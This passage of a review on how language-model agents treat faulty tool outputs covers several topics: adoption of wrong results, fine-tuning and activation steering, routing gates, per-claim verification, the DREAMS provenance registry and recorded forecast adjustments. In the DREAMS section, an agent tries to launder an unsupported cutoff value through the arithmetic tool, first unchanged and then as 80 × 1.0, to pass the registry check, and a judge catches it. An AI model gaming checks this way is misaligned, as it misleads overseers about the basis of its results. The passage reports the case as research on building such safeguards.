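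COMPARE helped most where the models had knowledge to compare with. Adoption fell by 12.6 points on facts that never change and by 4.3 on fast-changing ones. With the sub-agent, adoption fell from 33.0% to 11.4% for well-known novels but only from 58.2% to 54.1% for papers published after the models' training. An agent asked about a new compound is closer to the case of the recent papers, so the instruction would probably help it little. Telling a model to doubt a result is of limited use if the model has nothing better to replace it with, which is also why warnings alone about invalid formulas recovered much less accuracy than the right formula did.

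The figures for DISCLOSE are a poor measure of how well it serves its main purpose. An answer that gives the wrong value with a clear warning still counts as adoption, although the warning could be very valuable to the user.

### Training and steering

Yang and colleagues also trained three models on search questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate successful transcripts. One SFT version used only transcripts with correct search results, and a "recovery" version added 64 transcripts in which the model had resisted a wrong result. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer, from a pair of answers to the same wrong result, the one that resists it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) rewards correct answers, whether the search results were right or wrong.

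Each cell gives the change in accuracy when the results are correct, then the change in how often agents adopt wrong results, both in percentage points. A good method would leave the first number near zero and make the second strongly negative.

| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| SFT (recovery) | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
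| DPO | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only DPO lowered adoption in all three models, and only Qwen's reduction was larger than chance could easily produce. Qwen adopted 83.1% of wrong answers before training and still adopted nearly four in five afterward. Each method used at most a few hundred training examples or questions, so a developer with far more data could well do better. SFT also trained GPT-OSS and Gemma to imitate transcripts that Qwen had written, which may be why it hurt them more.

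Another method, distillation, trains a model to match a teacher model's word probabilities. When the search results were correct, it lowered Gemma-4-12B's accuracy from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%. It also slightly raised the model's adoption of planted answers. The distilled models encountered those answers on at most half as many questions as before. They seem to have learned to search less, or less effectively, rather than to judge what they found.

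In contrast to these weak results, simple classifiers could use the models' activations to tell the code executor's wrong outputs from its right ones. They scored 0.993 to 1.000, where guessing would score 0.5. For arithmetic, then, the models' activations contain information about the error, but that information doesn't determine the answer.

A classifier can pick up anything that accompanies an error, such as an unexpected sign, even if the model makes no use of it, so its success does not show that the models represent the result as wrong. These models can also do most of the arithmetic themselves, which gives them something to compare the result with. They have no such reference for the solubility of a new compound, so a classifier may not detect a solubility predictor's errors.

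Steering tries to make the difference count. Yang and colleagues averaged the change in activations between correct and wrong results, then added a multiple of it while the model wrote its answer. The test used 100 arithmetic problems:

| Model | Strength | Adoption of wrong results | Accuracy with wrong results | Accuracy with correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 58% | 23% | 100% |
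| Qwen3-30B | 0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 3% | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 46% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1 | 31% | 27% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 28% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.25 | 25% | 7% | 99% |

A gentle push gave Qwen six more correct answers out of 100, which could be chance. A strong push nearly eliminated adoption because it left Qwen hardly able to answer anything correctly. Pushing Gemma the opposite way, at a strength of −0.5, raised its accuracy when given wrong results from 17% to 36% and left adoption almost unchanged, which suggests that the direction does not simply represent distrust.

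The classifiers might be more useful as an alarm. Software could read the model's activations after each tool return and trigger a check when they look suspicious, without altering the model. This would require access to the model's internals, and Yang and colleagues did not try it.

### Letting software choose the source

If an agent copies its predictor regardless, ordinary software can decide which answer to use. Wang and Vemuri built a gate to do this when classifying research papers by subject. If enough of the linked papers whose subjects were known had the same subject, the gate used the answer from the agent with the lookup tool. Otherwise, it used the answer from the agent with the classifier.

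| Linked papers on the same subject | Agent with classifier | With the gate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 29% | 18% | 41% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 41% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 83% | 93% |
| All, equally weighted | 48.1% | 47.5% | 65.6% |

The gate recovers about half of the possible gain in the third group, but losses in the other groups cancel it out. The papers linked to a given paper can share a subject that isn't its own, and the gate cannot detect this because the paper's own subject is what has to be predicted. The gate could still be worthwhile on a collection where most papers belong to the third group. A single run had suggested an overall gain of 7 points, but the gain disappeared over five runs.

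A better gate might exist, so Wang and Vemuri estimated how much any gate could gain from the usual signals: how far the linked papers' subjects agree, how many links there are, and how confident the classifier is. For each paper, they found the 31 papers from other runs with the most similar signals and used whichever source had done best on those. Accuracy rose to 53.7%, closing 5.6 points of the 17.5-point gap between the agent with the classifier and the best choice of source. A cruder method recovered 2.7 points. The signals therefore seem to allow between a sixth and a third of the possible gain, and only 12–14% on the Wikipedia articles.

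This limit applies only to routing that uses those signals. The estimate left out the anomaly score and the text of the papers, either of which might reveal when the classifier is wrong. But it gives reason to doubt that a more sophisticated router would succeed with the same inputs. For a solubility predictor, a measured value for a similar compound may be more useful than any rule based on the predictor's confidence.

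### Checking each claim in its own call

Liu and Gao tested eight ways of presenting an analyser's notes to models that audit code. The wording that initially worked best presented each assurance as a claim still to be verified. When the assurances were false, it raised the share of vulnerable functions that DeepSeek-chat detected from 64% to 82% (corrected p = 0.001). On functions not used to choose the wording, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. A prompt chosen because it scored best among several will probably lose some of its advantage on new cases.

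Other simple changes did no better. Printing the source line that a note cited had no effect, even though the line contradicted the note. Removing all assurances lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true, because true assurances were useful.

The remedy that worked for one model splits the task into two calls. In the first, the model checks whether the code supports each claim in the notes. In the second, it audits the code using the confirmed notes and a separate list of the claims that the code contradicts. Liu and Gao fixed this procedure and their hypotheses in advance, then ran it once on new functions. When the notes contained false assurances, the share of vulnerable functions that DeepSeek-chat detected rose from 54% to 66%. It detected 23 that it had previously missed, but missed 6 that it had previously detected. Its accuracy with true notes did not change.

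Qwen-Plus's detection rate rose from 78% to 84% with false notes and fell by 5 points with true notes, though both changes could be due to chance. If the figures are accurate, the procedure would help Qwen-Plus only when false notes made up more than about 45% of cases.

Part of DeepSeek-chat's gain may come from a hint, since telling it that the code contradicts "this index is checked" points to a missing check. With the refuted claims shown, it did better than it did on the same functions with true notes, where it detected about 60%. A hint would also explain why, in an earlier comparison, withholding the refuted claims helped by only 6 points, while showing them helped by 13.

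The procedure doubles the number of calls, and it needs something to check the claims against, such as the code that Liu and Gao's models had. No text can confirm or refute a bare prediction of −2.0 for compound K, but a separate call could check whether the request contained the right structure and a temperature in kelvin, whether K is within the validity range, and whether the chemist's message contains a conflicting measurement.

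### Rejecting numbers without a source

Software can also stop an agent from using any number that has no recorded origin. *DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system of agents that plans and runs density functional theory calculations.

Every tool result gets its own identifier in a registry that the agents cannot alter. To use a number in a later call, an agent must supply the number, the identifier of its source and a reason for using it. Ordinary software checks that the entry exists and contains the same value. A language-model judge then assesses each setting separately, and another assesses whether the settings fit together. If any check fails, the tool doesn't run. Agents also have to do arithmetic through a tool, so that sums and differences get their own entries. When the agents submit a report, another judge traces each number back through every call that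 contributed to it.

The judges matter because agents tried to bypass the registry. In one study, the agents needed an energy cutoff, a setting that controls the precision of the calculation. Results were still changing at the highest value tested, 80 rydbergs, so the selection tool registered no recommendation. An agent then tried to create a valid entry for 80 by passing it through the arithmetic tool unchanged. When the judge rejected this, the agent tried 80 × 1.0, which the judge also rejected. A check that only matched values to entries would have accepted both results. A longer test later gave a cutoff of 95 rydbergs.

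Wang and colleagues ran this study, on how carbon monoxide binds to platinum, with and without the checks:

| | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Essential steps that succeeded | 81% | 100% |
| Difference from a human expert's result | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Tokens per run | 1.8 million | 23.9 million |

The system without checks got nearly the right answer partly because its errors cancelled out. It had accepted settings from tests whose results never stabilized. Judged only by the final number, the checks would seem to add almost nothing, but the same errors could easily not cancel for another material.

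Runs with the checks used about 13 times as many input tokens as runs without them. In a typical run, the judges account for roughly 40% of the increase and the agents' extra work accounts for the rest. Some of that work proved unnecessary. The final judge rejected one report because no test supported the vacuum spacing, the empty gap between copies of the surface in the simulation. The agents ran the test and repeated the final calculations, although the test showed that the original spacing had been accurate enough. Developers can switch off individual checks, so they could reserve the full set for results that support a decision.

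On 145 test cases, the judge used in these studies accepted five faulty calls and rejected two valid ones. The researchers had refined its rules on similar cases, so it may do worse on other kinds.

A number with a recorded source can still be wrong, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their fully checked calculations favour one binding site for carbon monoxide, but they conclude that calculations at this level of theory are unlikely to match experiment fully. A surrogate model's bad prediction would likewise have a valid entry in the registry. The registry would be more useful for predictors if each entry also included the prediction's uncertainty interval and the model's validity range, so that software could reject predictions for compounds outside that range.

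### Limiting the agent to recorded adjustments

An agent that never departs from a prediction also makes mistakes. In the shop example, the forecast knows nothing of the street festival, but the agent may have read about it. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, built a system for such cases at the travel company Trip.com. A forecasting model, TimesFM, produces a baseline from past sales, and an agent may revise a copy of it in four ways:

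- start from the baseline
- multiply, add to or cap the values in a range of dates
- replace the values on particular dates
- apply a list of such changes

The agent must give evidence for each change and state its confidence in it. Software rejects changes to past sales, the baseline forecast or dates outside the forecast period. The baseline therefore remains available, and a planner can see what the agent changed and why.

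The test used daily ticket sales on one Chinese air route. The average errors below cover 126 days, including four holidays, and are in arbitrary units because the company rescaled the data. Prophet, a standard forecasting program, also received holiday dates. The second and third rows are calculated from the published averages.

| Days | Agent | TimesFM alone | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring Festival (9 days) | 89 | 743 | 509 |
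| All four holidays (20 days) | 85 | 558 | 342 |
| All other days (106 days) | 205 | 204 | 153 |
| Whole period | 186 | 260 | 183 |

Repeating TimesFM's forecasts unchanged would have been a serious mistake on the holidays. On ordinary days, the agent barely changed those forecasts and kept their errors, so Prophet did as well as the agent over the whole period. Starting from a better baseline would probably have helped more than further revisions.

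The task may not have needed a language model. According to the log, the agent replaced the Spring Festival forecast with the previous year's sales on the matching days of the lunar calendar, adjusted for the change in normal sales. A short program with a holiday calendar could do the same, but Liao and colleagues did not compare the agent with one. The system also records lessons from past errors. In two later weeks, this memory made one forecast slightly worse (176 against 172) and the other better (60 against 93), so it is unclear whether the memory helps.

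The log makes bad adjustments easier to find but doesn't prevent them. For New Year, the agent multiplied the baseline by 0.60 because sales a year earlier had been 808 on the holiday and 1,337 the day after. Anyone can check that division and question whether a single day is enough evidence. The software would also have accepted a factor of 0.06, because it checks where a change applies but not how large it is. The agent's stated confidence follows rules in the prompt, such as 0.7 for one strong piece of evidence, so it isn't necessarily a calibrated probability.

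### When an adjustment helps

In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) survey systems in which a language model contributes to a forecast. They find written evidence most valuable when it contains information not yet reflected in the numerical data, such as a new policy or reports of an outbreak. They also cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

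The two findings are consistent. A language model that rereads the same sales figures will tend to share the forecast's errors, and in the shop example a correlation of 0.5 was enough to make the agent's own estimate useless. News of a festival is different because the forecast has not used it. But the agent still has to estimate how much the festival will raise sales. It may not know whether to order 75 units or 150, and a wrong guess can be worse than no adjustment. Humans have the same difficulty, and Liao and colleagues cite research in which planners' manual adjustments introduced bias and overreaction.

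Once the outcomes are known, a team can measure whether its agent's adjustments help by comparing the errors of the baseline and revised forecasts for each type of event. If adjustments for holidays lower the error but adjustments for news stories raise it, the team can allow the holiday adjustments and block the ones for news stories.

Past events are a poor test of an agent's adjustments to a forecast. Xu and colleagues warn that a language model's training data may include the outcomes, or that the model may retrieve information that did not exist when the forecast was due. An adjustment for a well-known event can look like good judgement when the model is only recalling what happened, so a test should count only adjustments that the agent recorded before the outcome.
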